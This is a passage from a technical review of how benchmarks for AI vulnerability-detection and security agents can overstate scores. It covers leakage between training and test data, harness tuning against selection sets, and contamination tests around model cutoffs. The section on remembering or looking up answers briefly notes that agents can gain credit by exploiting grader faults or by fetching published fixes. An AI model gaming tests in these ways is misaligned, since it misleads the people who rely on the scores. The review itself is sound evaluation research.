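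The deduplicated split has no row because it turned out equivalent to the random one. The script was supposed to remove methods with a Jaccard similarity (the number of elements two items share divided by the number found in either) of 0.8 or more. That this changed nothing is odd, because the data set includes thousands of vulnerable methods alongside their patched versions, and many of those pairs must be nearly identical. Perhaps the script exempts such pairs. JavaVulBench says random splits inflate scores because of near-copies, but it does not measure their effect.

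The test sets also differ in size, so the splitting rule is not the only thing that changes from row to row. The project-disjoint set has 4,167 methods and the temporal set has 12,139. The fine-tuned models are small and old. CodeBERT dates from 2020 and has 125 million parameters, far fewer than the models that run today's agents.

### The same comparison on C and C++ code

In older studies of C and C++ code, scores also fell by widely varying amounts, from 2 points to 36. *DiverseVul* (2023) merged its data set with five earlier ones, trained on a random 80 percent of the combined data, and then repeated the training with 95 projects held out. *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (2022) reports a similar comparison on Big-Vul alone.

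| Model | Data | F1, same projects in training and test | F1, unseen projects | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 Small | DiverseVul and five others | 0.451 | 0.094 | 36 |
| CodeBERT | DiverseVul and five others | 0.379 | 0.119 | 26 |
| LineVul | Big-Vul | 0.840 | 0.714 | 13 |
| UniXcoder | Big-Vul | 0.863 | 0.767 | 10 |
| DeepDFA | Big-Vul | 0.705 | 0.686 | 2 |

LineVul is a fine-tuned CodeBERT, so essentially the same model lost 42 points in one study, 26 in another and 13 in a third. These losses vary too much for a fixed correction to predict a model's score on new projects from its random-split score.

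Some of the falls are certainly real. CodeT5 Small's recall fell from 42 percent to 7 percent on the unseen projects, and recall is calculated only on vulnerable functions, so their rarity in the test set doesn't affect it. Weighting mistakes on vulnerable functions more heavily during training raised F1 on unseen projects from 0.094 to 0.172, still far below the 0.483 the same method achieved on the random split.

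Names and coding style are a likely cause of the lower scores on unseen projects. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) found that scores fell by 11 points on average and by 32 at most, and suggests that models pick up on a project's style and naming conventions. DeepDFA's small loss fits this explanation, because its design draws on the analysis of how values move through a program. *LineVD* (2022) is a partial counterexample, because it reports only slightly lower scores on unseen projects even though its researchers also expected variable and function names to help within a project.

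Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) used a cleaner design in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*. They trained CodeBERT once and tested it separately on familiar cases, new patterns of fix, unseen projects and flaws disclosed in 2024. Each group paired vulnerable functions with their patched versions, so exactly half the cases in every group were vulnerable, and differences in how common vulnerable cases were could not distort the comparison.

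Accuracy was 0.574 on the later flaws and 0.517 on the unseen projects, compared with 0.5 for guessing. CodeBERT labelled both halves correctly in 39.5 percent of the familiar pairs, but in only 22.5 percent of pairs with new patterns, 19.8 percent of later pairs and 18.9 percent of pairs from unseen projects. Guessing each label independently would get both right in 25 percent of pairs. Together, the accuracy and pair figures for unseen projects imply that the model gave the flawed and repaired versions the same label about two thirds of the time.

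The groups for unseen projects and later flaws have only about 150 and 120 pairs, so the difference between 18.9 and 19.8 percent is not meaningful. The drop from 39.5 percent to either figure is large enough to take seriously. However, the study covers only memory and resource flaws, and for long functions it gave the model only extracts around the changed lines.

### VentiVul

Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, built VentiVul, a test set newer than all the data their classifiers had trained on. It contains 100 Linux and 100 Chromium CVEs disclosed on or after May 1, 2025. They checked each CVE and its fix by hand and extracted 263 vulnerable functions with their patched versions. They then added the other functions from the same source files, for a total of 13,326. About 2 percent of the functions are vulnerable, which is closer to the proportion a tool would encounter when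 scanning real files.

They trained LineVul separately on four older data sets and applied each version to VentiVul without retraining.

| LineVul trained on | F1 on its own data set | F1 on VentiVul | Recall on VentiVul | Pairs with both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet (artificial code) | 0.945 | 0.044 | 81% | 1.5% |
| Devign | 0.601 | 0.039 | 100% | 0% |
| Big-Vul | 0.910 | 0.069 | 35% | 2.3% |
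| ICVul | 0.517 | 0.043 | 65% | 5.3% |

Labelling every function in VentiVul vulnerable would give an F1 of 0.039. The Devign version labelled almost every function vulnerable, and the other versions scored only slightly higher. Another classifier, ReVeal, reached 0.087 at best.

The fall in F1 from 0.91 to 0.07 may not be due to the date gap alone, because several things changed at once. The rarity of vulnerable code in VentiVul accounts for little of the fall. If 6 percent of the Big-Vul test cases were vulnerable, as in the data set as a whole, the same error rates would still give an F1 of about 0.88 on VentiVul. New projects can't explain the fall either, because Big-Vul contains a lot of Chromium and Linux code.

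Labelling errors may explain more. In a sample of functions from Big-Vul, *DiverseVul* found only a quarter of the labels correct and half of the functions irrelevant to the flaw in question. A classifier that learns to reproduce such labels will score well on Big-Vul and badly on more carefully labelled code. LineVul's results on the other old data sets are consistent with this. The version trained on Big-Vul scored 0.13 on ICVul, 0.02 on Devign and 0 on Juliet, with no deliberate time gap between training and test data. A project-disjoint split of Big-Vul would not reveal this problem, since both sides were labelled by the same procedure, and that may be why the falls in score on Big-Vul look so mild.

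*Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the 2020 study, has the same problem. Its Real-Vul data set orders the vulnerable functions of ten projects by the date of the fix and uses the first 80 percent for training and the last 20 percent for testing. The classifiers' F1 scores were up to 91 points lower than on their original data sets. But Real-Vul also includes each project's whole codebase, so the test set has more than 800 other functions for every vulnerable one, which alone would greatly reduce the precision of most classifiers.

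### What carries over to agents

A project-disjoint split is meant to prevent leaks between training and test data, so it serves that purpose only if someone has fine-tuned the agent's model on the benchmark's cases or adjusted its harness to them. Otherwise, the project-disjoint test set is just a selection of cases, and the falls in these tables do not apply.

Szolnoki and Antal also tested eight larger language models without fine-tuning, on samples of 200 methods from each test set. GPT-4o scored 0.419 on the project-disjoint sample and 0.488 on the temporal sample, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.400 and 0.296. Neither model was fine-tuned on JavaVulBench, so its training set could not leak into their results, yet their scores differed by 7 and 10 points depending on which cases they received. These gaps are about as large as GraphCodeBERT's loss on unseen projects, so a modest difference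 between two test sets is weak evidence of a leak.

Models that haven't been fine-tuned can also score low for other reasons. Lu and Lagaisse tested four open-weight language models from 2024 and early 2025 on VentiVul, and none exceeded an F1 of 0.054 when unusable replies counted as errors. The models saw one function at a time and had no tools. An agent can follow a value through the rest of the program and test its ideas by running code, so we can infer very little from these results about agents in late 2026.

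Classifiers and agents also differ in the shortcuts they can use. A classifier only has to output a label, so it can score better by guessing from a project's naming habits. An agent in a suite like CyberGym has to produce an input that crashes the program, which it can't do just by spotting a suspicious-looking function name.

Some of these lessons also apply to agents. A suite that draws heavily on a few projects mostly measures performance on those projects, whether or not anyone has trained on it. The share of safe code in the test still determines how many false alarms a given error rate produces, which matters a great deal to anyone who runs an agent on a whole codebase. Dates matter even without fine-tuning because of contamination, and JavaVulBench includes an audit for it. In *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed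 23 studies of related tasks, such as rating the severity of known flaws. They recommend using time-ordered splits by default and stating each model's knowledge cutoff.

Leakage recurs once developers use benchmark cases to improve an agent, though probably in another form. An agent that has practised on ImageMagick flaws may have learned how ImageMagick's test programs read their input, which would help it with other ImageMagick cases but hardly at all with software for smart cards.

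## What are the training, selection and test sets for an agent?

Developers can fit an agent to benchmark cases through the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or through the harness. A developer or another AI system can rewrite the harness after reading the records of failed attempts, so a test can be compromised even if the weights never change. For example, if the person who rewrote the harness's instructions had studied an ImageMagick flaw that is also in the test set, the score will be too high.

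The test cases need to be separate from those used to train the weights and from those used to write the harness. To check this, readers need to know which cases the model trained on, both in the developer's fine-tuning and in the original training data (contamination), and which cases anyone consulted while writing the harness. The harness is easier to audit because it consists of text and short scripts, which a reader can search for project names or copied fixes in a way that isn't possible with weights.

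Some systems combine the two. *Mastermind* describes a system for reproducing known flaws in which a trained planning model advises a second model whose weights stay fixed. The planner is effectively part of the second model's harness, but checking it for leaks means checking what its weights were trained on.

### How Reinforcement Building divides its data

In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) kept the model's weights fixed and automatically rewrote the harness for agents that repair flaws. A patch passes if the program still builds and the proof of concept no longer triggers the flaw.

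In each round of improving the harness, the agent attempts a batch of training cases, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the results and proposes changes. An automatic check then keeps a change only if it raises the agent's score on the selection set.

| Role | Source | Cases | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | ARVO | 153 | 59 |
| Selection | SEC-bench, first part | 40 | 7 |
| Test | SEC-bench, second part | 200 | 29 |
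| Test | CyberGym-E2E | 41 | 30 |
| Test | PatchBench | 53 | 23 |

The CyberGym-E2E and PatchBench cases come from splits that those suites label "development". Lbath and colleagues did no development on them, so they are test cases here.

No training project appears in any test set. Claude Opus 5.5 reads everything about the training cases, including the developers' fixes, and a filter removes any proposed change that names a file or function from those fixes. Claude never receives the agent's attempts on selection or test cases. The only information it receives from the selection set is the statistics for its proposals and the error messages of any new tools.

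Lbath and colleagues repeated a shorter version of the process without the fixes to check whether the gains depended on reading them. The smallest model's score on the SEC-bench test cases still rose from 4.0 to 20.2 percent. The full process had reached 23.0 percent after its first accepted change, so the fixes seem to have contributed little by that stage.

The one stated exception to the separation by project is that five of the seven selection projects also appear in the SEC-bench test set, though with different cases. Information about those projects can influence the harness only through the gate's results, which limits its effect, but the gate may still favour changes that happen to suit them. A SEC-bench score that excluded the five projects would help show whether this happened, but Lbath and colleagues do not give one. The other two test sets share no projects with the selection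 set.

These are the percentages of test cases solved before and after the harness was rebuilt:

| Model | SEC-bench | CyberGym-E2E | PatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.5 → 77.7 | 40.2 → 70.7 | 5.3 → 18.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.8 → 40.8 | 4.9 → 17.1 | 0.0 → 10.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.5 → 91.8 | 58.7 → 73.9 | 16.0 → 28.3 |

All nine gains are statistically significant. Gemma-4-31B gained almost as much on CyberGym-E2E as on SEC-bench, which suggests that the five shared projects explain little of its improvement. The other two models gained at least twice as many points on SEC-bench as on either of the other suites, which could be because the selection cases also come from SEC-bench or because the other suites are harder. The smaller test sets give rough estimates. For example, Gemma-4-E4B's gain on CyberGym-E2E is five more solved cases out of 41.

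These results are good evidence that the rebuilt harnesses work on new projects. They are weaker evidence that the harnesses work on new kinds of flaw, because the training and test cases are both mostly crashes that a sanitizer can detect in C and C++ programs.

The same split can test changes to the model's weights. When Lbath and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B on the same 153 flaws and kept the original harness, it scored 57.5 percent on SEC-bench, 53.7 percent on CyberGym-E2E and 17.0 percent on PatchBench. After much longer training, its SEC-bench score matched that of the rebuilt harness.

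### Why the best version's score is too high

Luck alone lifts the best selection score above that version's true success rate, as the earlier example of ten equally good versions showed. A second run can reveal this effect. Suppose a developer runs five versions of a harness twice, and each version has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 selection cases.

| Version | Cases solved, first run | Cases solved, fresh run |
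|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 21 |
| B | 22 | 18 |
| C | 16 | 20 |
| D | 24 | 19 |
| E | 20 | 23 |

After the first run, the developer would pick D and might report a score of 60 percent. D was just lucky, and in the fresh run it solves 19 cases, or 47.5 percent. The inflation grows with the number of versions, and the best score averages about 59 percent with five versions and about 67 percent with 40.

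Noise in real evaluations can be large enough to matter. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which studied automatic improvement of harnesses for general coding agents, evaluated one unchanged harness twice, each time averaging three runs over 108 tasks. The scores were 33.95 percent and 31.79 percent.

Reinforcement Building guards against this kind of luck by repeating the comparison. In each round, Claude Opus 5.5 proposes two alternative sets of changes, and the gate runs the current harness and both candidates several times on the 40 selection cases. It provisionally picks the candidate with the larger gain if a gain that large would arise by chance no more than 30 percent of the time. It then runs the current harness and the winner again and compares them using only the new runs, with a stricter limit of 10 percent.

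For the two Gemma models, the gate accepted the changes in five of the 22 rounds, with gains of 12 to 32.5 points on the fresh runs. If none of the proposed changes had made any difference, it would have accepted about one round in 22 by chance, so most of the accepted changes probably helped.

A separate check tests whether new tools work. In one round, a proposal raised the selection score by 15 points even though the tool it added had failed in 590 of 611 calls. The check rejected the proposal, and Claude Opus 5.5 repaired the tool in the next round.

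Fresh runs can't remove the luck that comes from reusing the same 40 selection cases. A change that happens to suit four of them will do well on those four again, however often the gate repeats the comparison, and only new cases can show whether it helps elsewhere. The accepted changes for Gemma-4-31B gained 12.5 and 32.5 points, 45 in total, on fresh runs of the selection cases, but the finished harness gained 32.2 on the SEC-bench test cases. For Gemma-4-E4B, the total was 53 points and the test gain was 36.1. The selection results alone would have overstated the improvement for both models, although adding up gains from different rounds is a rough method and the test cases may be harder to improve on.

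Selection can still be useful, because the version with the best selection score is often a good one, even if the score exaggerates how good it is. In 15 of 18 runs in *VERSE*, the version chosen on the selection set did at least as well on the test set as the last version produced. Across all the runs, it scored up to 6.8 points higher and never more than 1.6 points lower.

### When the optimizer can read the selection set

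The selection set protects less against overfitting if whoever improves the harness can study it. In Reinforcement Building, the optimizer (the model that proposes changes) gets only summary statistics and error messages from the selection set. VERSE also reports to its optimizer which selection tasks the latest change fixed or broke, but not what the tasks contain. Wang, Ge and colleagues acknowledge that selection scores may be higher than test scores for this reason.

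In *MetaVul*, Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave their optimizer far more information. Their agents label functions as vulnerable or safe, and the optimizer reads the agent's prediction and the correct label for every function in the selection set. These functions therefore serve as both training and selection data, though Ceka and colleagues call them a validation set. The set has 202 pairs, each with a vulnerable function and a safe counterpart.

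The test set comes from a different collection, PrimeVul, and the optimizer never sees it. Ceka and colleagues found five PrimeVul pairs that also appeared in the selection set and removed them, leaving 430. A pair counts as solved only if the agent labels both functions correctly. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained over the original harness.

| Model | Gain on selection pairs | Gain on test pairs |
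|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 21.3 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.8 | 25.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.3 | 8.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.4 | 5.6 |

Three of the four models kept between a third and just over half of their gain on the test pairs, while DeepSeek gained more on the test pairs than on the selection pairs. The smaller gains could reflect overfitting to the selection pairs, but PrimeVul is also a hard collection, and comparing the two columns doesn't separate these effects. MetaVul's gains shrank less than those in an earlier study cited by Ceka and colleagues, in which a harness was improved on the evaluation tasks themselves and its gains largely disappeared on new tasks.

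The test figures may also reflect some selection. Each figure is the score of the best harness from a shortlist of up to five that did well on the selection pairs. If PrimeVul scores were used to choose the best one, luck could have added two or three points to DeepSeek's result, far too little to explain a gain of 25.8.

Part of the improvement may come from a general shift towards caution. All the shortlisted harnesses flagged 31 to 49 percent fewer functions than the original and raised fewer false alarms. Flagging fewer functions could improve results on almost any collection where the original flagged too many. With GPT-4o, even the improved harnesses did worse than chance. They solved 79 to 101 of the 430 test pairs, up from 71 for the original, while guessing each label at random would solve about 108.

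### What "unseen" means

Nearly every study describes its test cases as unseen or held out, but these terms mean different things in different studies. In *Mastermind*, the 260 training tasks and the 200 test tasks all come from CyberGym. The test tasks are different cases from the training tasks, but much of CyberGym comes from a few projects. Unless the tasks were split by project, many of the test tasks will come from projects that also appear in the training set.

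MetaVul's test pairs come from another collection, and Ceka and colleagues removed exact duplicates. They don't describe separating the data by project, so a function counted as unseen could still come from a project in the training set. Reinforcement Building uses different projects for training and testing, which makes its claim about new projects stronger.

*VERSE* uses bug reports in Python projects from releases up to February 2026 as its training and selection tasks. One test set has 108 Python tasks from the March release. An out-of-distribution set has 107 tasks from the July release, 20 in Python and the rest in Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript. VERSE's best harness solved 42.3 percent of the March tasks and 37.7 percent of the July tasks, while the strongest existing methods reached 39.2 and 29.3 percent, so its lead grew from 3.1 to 8.4 percentage points. Because the July set changes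 both the date and the mix of languages, these scores can't separate the effects of the two changes or rule out that the July tasks were harder for other reasons.

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) shows why the kind of weakness also matters. The study trained a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a user's own computer, on Linux privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account tries to gain full control of the machine. The test set consists of 12 fixed scenarios. For training, a program generated many variations on ten families of weakness.

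The training data excluded the passwords, file paths and other specific values in the test scenarios, and an automatic scan found no matches. The selection cases had separate values too, so the model could not succeed by remembering a password. However, ten of the 12 test scenarios belonged to a family the model had trained on. Of the other two, one had no close counterpart in training, but the model could already solve it before training. The other came from a family that Normann and colleagues had deliberately left out of training.

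Training raised the success rate from 40.8 to 93.3 percent over 120 runs. The trained model succeeded in all ten runs of every scenario from a familiar family, but in only two of ten runs of the one scenario from the withheld family. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, solved that scenario every time without this training, so it isn't exceptionally difficult. The 93.3 percent mostly measures success on new examples of familiar weaknesses, and a single withheld scenario isn't enough to establish how well such training transfers between families.

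The selection set helped detect overfitting that was not visible in the training scores, even though it shared its families with the training set. Normann and colleagues compared four versions of the training process, and success on the selection cases peaked at 87 to 90 percent. By the end of training it had fallen to between 75 and 87 percent, while success on the training cases stayed high. The version they chose had scored 90 percent on the selection cases, which is lower than its test score. Choosing the best version inflates its selection score, but easier test cases can hide this effect.

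Harnesses can also be tested on unseen models, since a harness may compensate for one model's habits in a way that doesn't help another. In Reinforcement Building, a harness made for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's SEC-bench score by 24.5 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. MetaVul's harnesses transferred more consistently, improving results by 4.7 to 14.7 points on all four models that Ceka and colleagues tried in the main transfer experiment. MetaVul's agents only have to read and label a function, while a repair agent has to edit files and run programs over many steps, so a repair harness may end up fitted to more of one model's habits.

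### From software engineering to CyberGym

A model trained on one task can also do poorly on a related one. In CyberGym's original experiments in 2025, Wang and colleagues tested three models tuned for software engineering: SWE-Gym-32B, R2E-Gym-32B and OpenHands-LM-32B. All three did well on SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can resolve reported problems in real projects, but none solved more than 2.0 percent of CyberGym's tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model, solved 17.9 percent in the same harness.

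Wang and colleagues call these low scores poor generalisation, but they give no CyberGym scores for the same models before the tuning, so the tuning might have helped a little, made no difference or done harm. The models are also fairly small and might have scored badly whatever their training. The safest conclusion is that a high SWE-bench score did not guarantee a good CyberGym score in 2025.

### What MiMo-V2.6's CyberGym score can show

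Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models, Pro and Flash, that were trained to reproduce known flaws, which is CyberGym's main task. Their training included cases from OSS-Fuzz, which is also CyberGym's source. Pro scored 94.0 percent on CyberGym and Flash scored 95.1 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for the previous generation's Pro model.

Xiaomi describes in detail how it stopped models from looking up published fixes during coding tasks, but it does not describe removing CyberGym's cases, or other cases from the same projects, from the OSS-Fuzz training data. The team may have removed shared cases without saying so. If it removed only those exact cases, other cases from the same projects could still be in the training data.

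Xiaomi also changed the test, CyberGym. It says that it "corrected the flawed evaluation environments" by the method it used to build its training tasks. In those tasks, the description gives the exact type of crash and the function where it must happen, and an input passes only if its crash matches both. The faults that Ding and Wu found in CyberGym are good reasons to want a stricter check, but the change makes the test more like the training and means that the scores are not directly comparable with those from the original suite.

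The scores can show that both models are very good at reproducing known OSS-Fuzz flaws in a format close to the one they practised on. We can't infer from them how much of that ability would carry over to an unfamiliar project, let alone whether the models could find a flaw without a description. Xiaomi's results on other security suites provide some further evidence.

| Suite | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
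|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, as modified | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | not reported |
| SEC Bench Pro | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

The new models improved on all four suites, so memorised CyberGym cases can't fully explain the gains. SEC Bench Pro is the closest of the other three to the training task, because agents must reproduce complex flaws from bug reports, and the Pro model's score on it rose by almost 49 points. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the security training, because only 4 percent of the tasks in this stage of training were about security and the models also improved greatly at general coding.

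Flash scored slightly higher than Pro on CyberGym but 12 to 23 points lower on the other suites. Both models may be too close to the maximum CyberGym score for the stronger one to show an advantage, or training on very similar tasks may have made up for Flash's weaknesses. A test on projects absent from the training data would help distinguish these explanations. Xiaomi has also released about 1,000 vulnerability-reproduction tasks for others to train on, and anyone could compare those with CyberGym's public list of cases as a partial check for overlap.

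## Could an agent score well by remembering or looking up the answer?

The flaws in most of these suites have public fixes, and many have public bug reports, so an agent can sometimes get credit without doing the work a task should measure. In the Seedlabel example, the model's training data may have included the developers' patch, which reveals the missing length check. An agent with web access may find the patch during the test. An agent may also exploit a fault in the test environment and get credit for a file that doesn't demonstrate the flaw.

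Each of these routes needs its own check. Contamination affects only flaws older than the model's knowledge cutoff, so newer test cases prevent it. But an agent can still look up a solution when the benchmark is newer than the model, as CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, pointed out in December 2025. Neither newer cases nor an offline test will help if the grader is faulty.

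### Success before and after the cutoff

The usual test for contamination compares a model's success on flaws disclosed before its cutoff with its success on later ones. A model that is helped by memory should do better on the older flaws. Wang and colleagues made this comparison in CyberGym's main setting, where the agent receives a description of the flaw. They included the four models that had more than 50 cases newer than their cutoff. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

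| Model | Older cases solved | Newer cases solved | Older minus newer, in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | −0.6 | −8 to 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 4.1 | 0 to 8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | −0.2 | −5 to 5 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | −0.4 | −3 to 2 |

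Wang and colleagues report no statistically significant difference for any of the four and conclude that contamination had a limited impact. For GPT-4.1, two standard tests gave p-values of 0.11 and 0.13. This means that if the true success rates were equal, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight or nine. Researchers conventionally call a result significant only when that probability is below one in 20.

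That convention limits false alarms. It doesn't turn a result above the line into evidence that nothing is there. The interval is more informative, because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well:

Difference = 9.74 − 5.63 = 4.1 points

Standard error = √(0.0974 × 0.9026 / 1,365 + 0.0563 × 0.9437 / 142) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

95% interval = 4.1 ± 1.96 × 2.1, or about 0 to 8 points

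(A method better suited to small counts gives about −1 to 7 points, which fits more comfortably with a p-value above 0.05.)

So the data are compatible with no effect of memory, but also with an effect that accounts for most of GPT-4.1's score on the older cases. The best single estimate of the effect is 4.1 points, which is 42 percent of that score. If GPT-4.1 had solved six of the newer cases instead of eight, the p-value would have been about 0.03 rather than 0.11, and the experiment would have counted as evidence of contamination.

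The comparison was likely to miss a moderate effect because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 142 newer cases. A comparison of this size would have an 80 percent chance of reaching significance only if GPT-4.1's true success rate on newer flaws were about 3 percent, a third of its rate on older ones.

Two of the other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, did about equally well on both groups. This counts against a large effect shared by all models, although their intervals allow for differences of several points. o4-mini solved so few cases that it could have remembered nearly all of them, even though its interval looks narrow. Models train on different data, so finding no sign of memorisation in one is weak evidence about another.

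The two groups differ in source as well as age. The newer cases seem to come almost entirely from the 139 that Wang and colleagues gathered themselves, while the older ones come from ARVO. If one collection is harder than the other, the difference in difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of memory, or could hide one.

Another reason for caution is that memory may not help much here. A model that remembers a fix knows roughly where the flaw is and what kind of mistake it was, but the description already gives the agent most of that. Memory should matter more at level 0, where the agent has to find the flaw unaided. Wang and colleagues report that, without descriptions, GPT-4.1 reproduced 5 of the 142 newer flaws, or 3.5 percent, the same rate as for the whole suite. Those five successes can't have come from memory of the fixes, but five is too few to conclude much from.

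### The same comparison for open-ended discovery

CyberGym-E2E is a better test because its agents receive no description of the flaw. Shi and colleagues compared success rates at stage S3, which requires the agent to find a crash, repair it and keep the developers' tests passing. Claude Opus 4.5 passed on 19.4 percent of the flaws from before its cutoff and 18.8 percent of the later ones, or 34.2 and 34.8 percent with no limit on cost. GPT-5.2 passed on 21.7 percent of the older flaws and 13.0 percent of the newer ones, with p-values of 0.16 and 0.19.

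Shi and colleagues call the success rates before and after the cutoff statistically indistinguishable. They don't give the number of cases in each group, but the percentages and p-values fit about 69 newer cases for Opus 4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.2, of which GPT-5.2 solved six. On those counts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in rates runs from about −2 to 19 points for GPT-5.2 and extends almost 10 points either side of zero for Opus 4.5. Samples this small can't show whether memory accounts for none of a model's score or a third of it.

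The test is weaker still because Shi and colleagues compare results by date only at S3, which accepts any flaw that the agent finds and repairs. Remembering the recorded flaw would help a model more at S4, which checks for that specific flaw.

They add that their result agrees with similar findings on Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because if every study is too small to detect a moderate effect, we should expect most of them to report no significant difference whether or not the effect exists. Pooling the cases from several suites would make such an effect easier to detect, which listing separate p-values above 0.05 does not do.

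The comparison is no longer possible on CyberGym for current models, because the suite's newest flaw dates from April 21, 2025, and Opus 4.5 already had a cutoff of May 2025. Wang and colleagues also argued that the consistently low success rates in their experiments would be surprising if models had memorised the answers. That was a fair point when the best agents solved about a fifth of the tasks, but it doesn't apply to an agent like GLM-5.3, which solved 85.3 percent. The high score doesn't show that GLM-5.3 remembered anything.

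### Evidence that memory gives little advantage

The most direct evidence against a memory effect comes from a study of classifiers whose training data are partly known. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) introduces CWE-Trace, a set of 834 pieces of Linux kernel code from 417 CVEs. Half are vulnerable and half are the patched versions. The samples are split by date into two groups, with 628 from 2024 or earlier and 206 from 2025. Two reviewers checked the samples by hand.

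Eight language models, used without further training, averaged 44.3 percent accuracy on the older samples and 44.7 percent on the newer ones, with refusals to answer counted as errors. Zibaeirad and Vieira then fine-tuned three models on each of five vulnerability data sets, producing 15 versions. Because those data sets are public, they could check which of the test CVEs were in each version's training set. Overall, the versions did no better on those CVEs than on the others. For example, one version of Qwen3-4B gained 33.2 points on CVEs from its training set and 36.0 points on the others. Most of that gain arose because the original model had often declined to answer.

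Training on the same CVEs that appear in the test set may not help a model. Zibaeirad and Vieira found that samples with the same CVE identifier often don't share code. One fix may touch many functions, and the training set may contain only the harmless ones. In the LineVul data set, the vulnerable function was missing from the training portion for all eight CVEs they verified. Other training samples had the wrong type of flaw. Zibaeirad and Vieira estimate that 84 percent of the 281 overlapping samples offered nothing useful to memorise.

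That estimate doesn't follow from their own counts. They attribute it to 88 samples with a wrong label and 49 samples from LineVul, and some samples are in both groups. Even if none were, the total would be 137 of 281, or 49 percent. So neither objection applies to at least half of the overlapping samples, and the explanation covers less of the result than they suggest. The finding that the versions did no better on CVEs they had seen doesn't depend on the estimate.

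A more basic problem is that none of the models could do the task. The best of the 23 averaged 52.1 percent, where guessing gives 50. The models weren't reciting remembered labels, since that would have raised their scores. But the result is much weaker evidence about a capable agent, which can use a vague memory of a bug report to decide where to start looking and then test its idea by running the program. Zibaeirad and Vieira caution that contamination may matter elsewhere, and that overlap in CVE identifiers is too crude a measure of it.

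In JavaVulBench, Szolnoki and Antal compared each model's F1 on a sample of 200 Java methods with its F1 on the methods in that sample whose CVEs appeared after the model's cutoff.

| Model | F1, all cases | F1, newer cases only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.302 | 0.286 |

The paper states that all four of these models, the strongest in the audit, scored higher on the newer cases, but its own table shows that DeepSeek-V3's score fell. The samples are also small. About an eighth of the full test set, roughly 25 methods, predates GPT-4o's cutoff, and leaving those out may explain that model's four-point rise.

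Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older cases happened to be harder. That is quite possible, and it undermines the comparison as a test of memory, because a difference in difficulty that can raise scores on the newer cases by several points can also hide an advantage of several points from memory on the older ones.

Some suites can't compare success rates before and after a model's cutoff. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes KEX-bench, which has 45 tasks based on 40 CVEs in the Linux and Windows kernels. Only three of the CVEs are newer than the models' cutoffs, and those three differ in operating system and difficulty, so Jang and colleagues rightly decline to calculate the two rates. Their tests set new random target values for each run, so an agent can't pass by repeating an old answer exactly. They acknowledge that a model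 could still use what it remembers about the flaw or about a published account of it.

### Why a missing drop proves little

An experiment outside security suggests that a steady success rate after the cutoff wouldn't rule out contamination, even in a suite with thousands of newer cases. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 1,643 problems that needed several steps of reasoning. A language model had created the problems from theorems in mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Scores rose by an average of 2.2 percentage points after the models' cutoffs.

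The researchers then blanked out words in abstracts from the same kind of source and had models fill them in. This time, scores were mostly lower on papers from after the cutoff. On one set of abstracts, three models' scores dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points when another model graded the answers. On a second set, the drop was 0.7 to 2.3 points. The wording of the question evidently mattered, because models did better on older papers only when the question repeated the original text.

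The result was similar for programming problems from LiveCodeBench, on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop. After a language model rewrote the problems without changing their solutions, the clear drop disappeared. Rewriting multiple-choice questions about news events reduced the drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini and turned GPT-4's small drop into a rise.

These experiments do not establish which papers were in the training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore used OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and chose 40 papers that the data definitely contain. They then estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer to each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5 percent of the fill-in questions but only 17.5 percent of the rewritten problems.

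This is relevant to CyberGym, whose descriptions are commit messages that GPT-4.1 rephrased. The rephrasing could have removed the familiar wording that would otherwise produce a drop. The parallel is loose, though, because GPT-4.1 kept the names of functions and files, which are strong clues for a model that has seen the fix, and the program's source code is unchanged.

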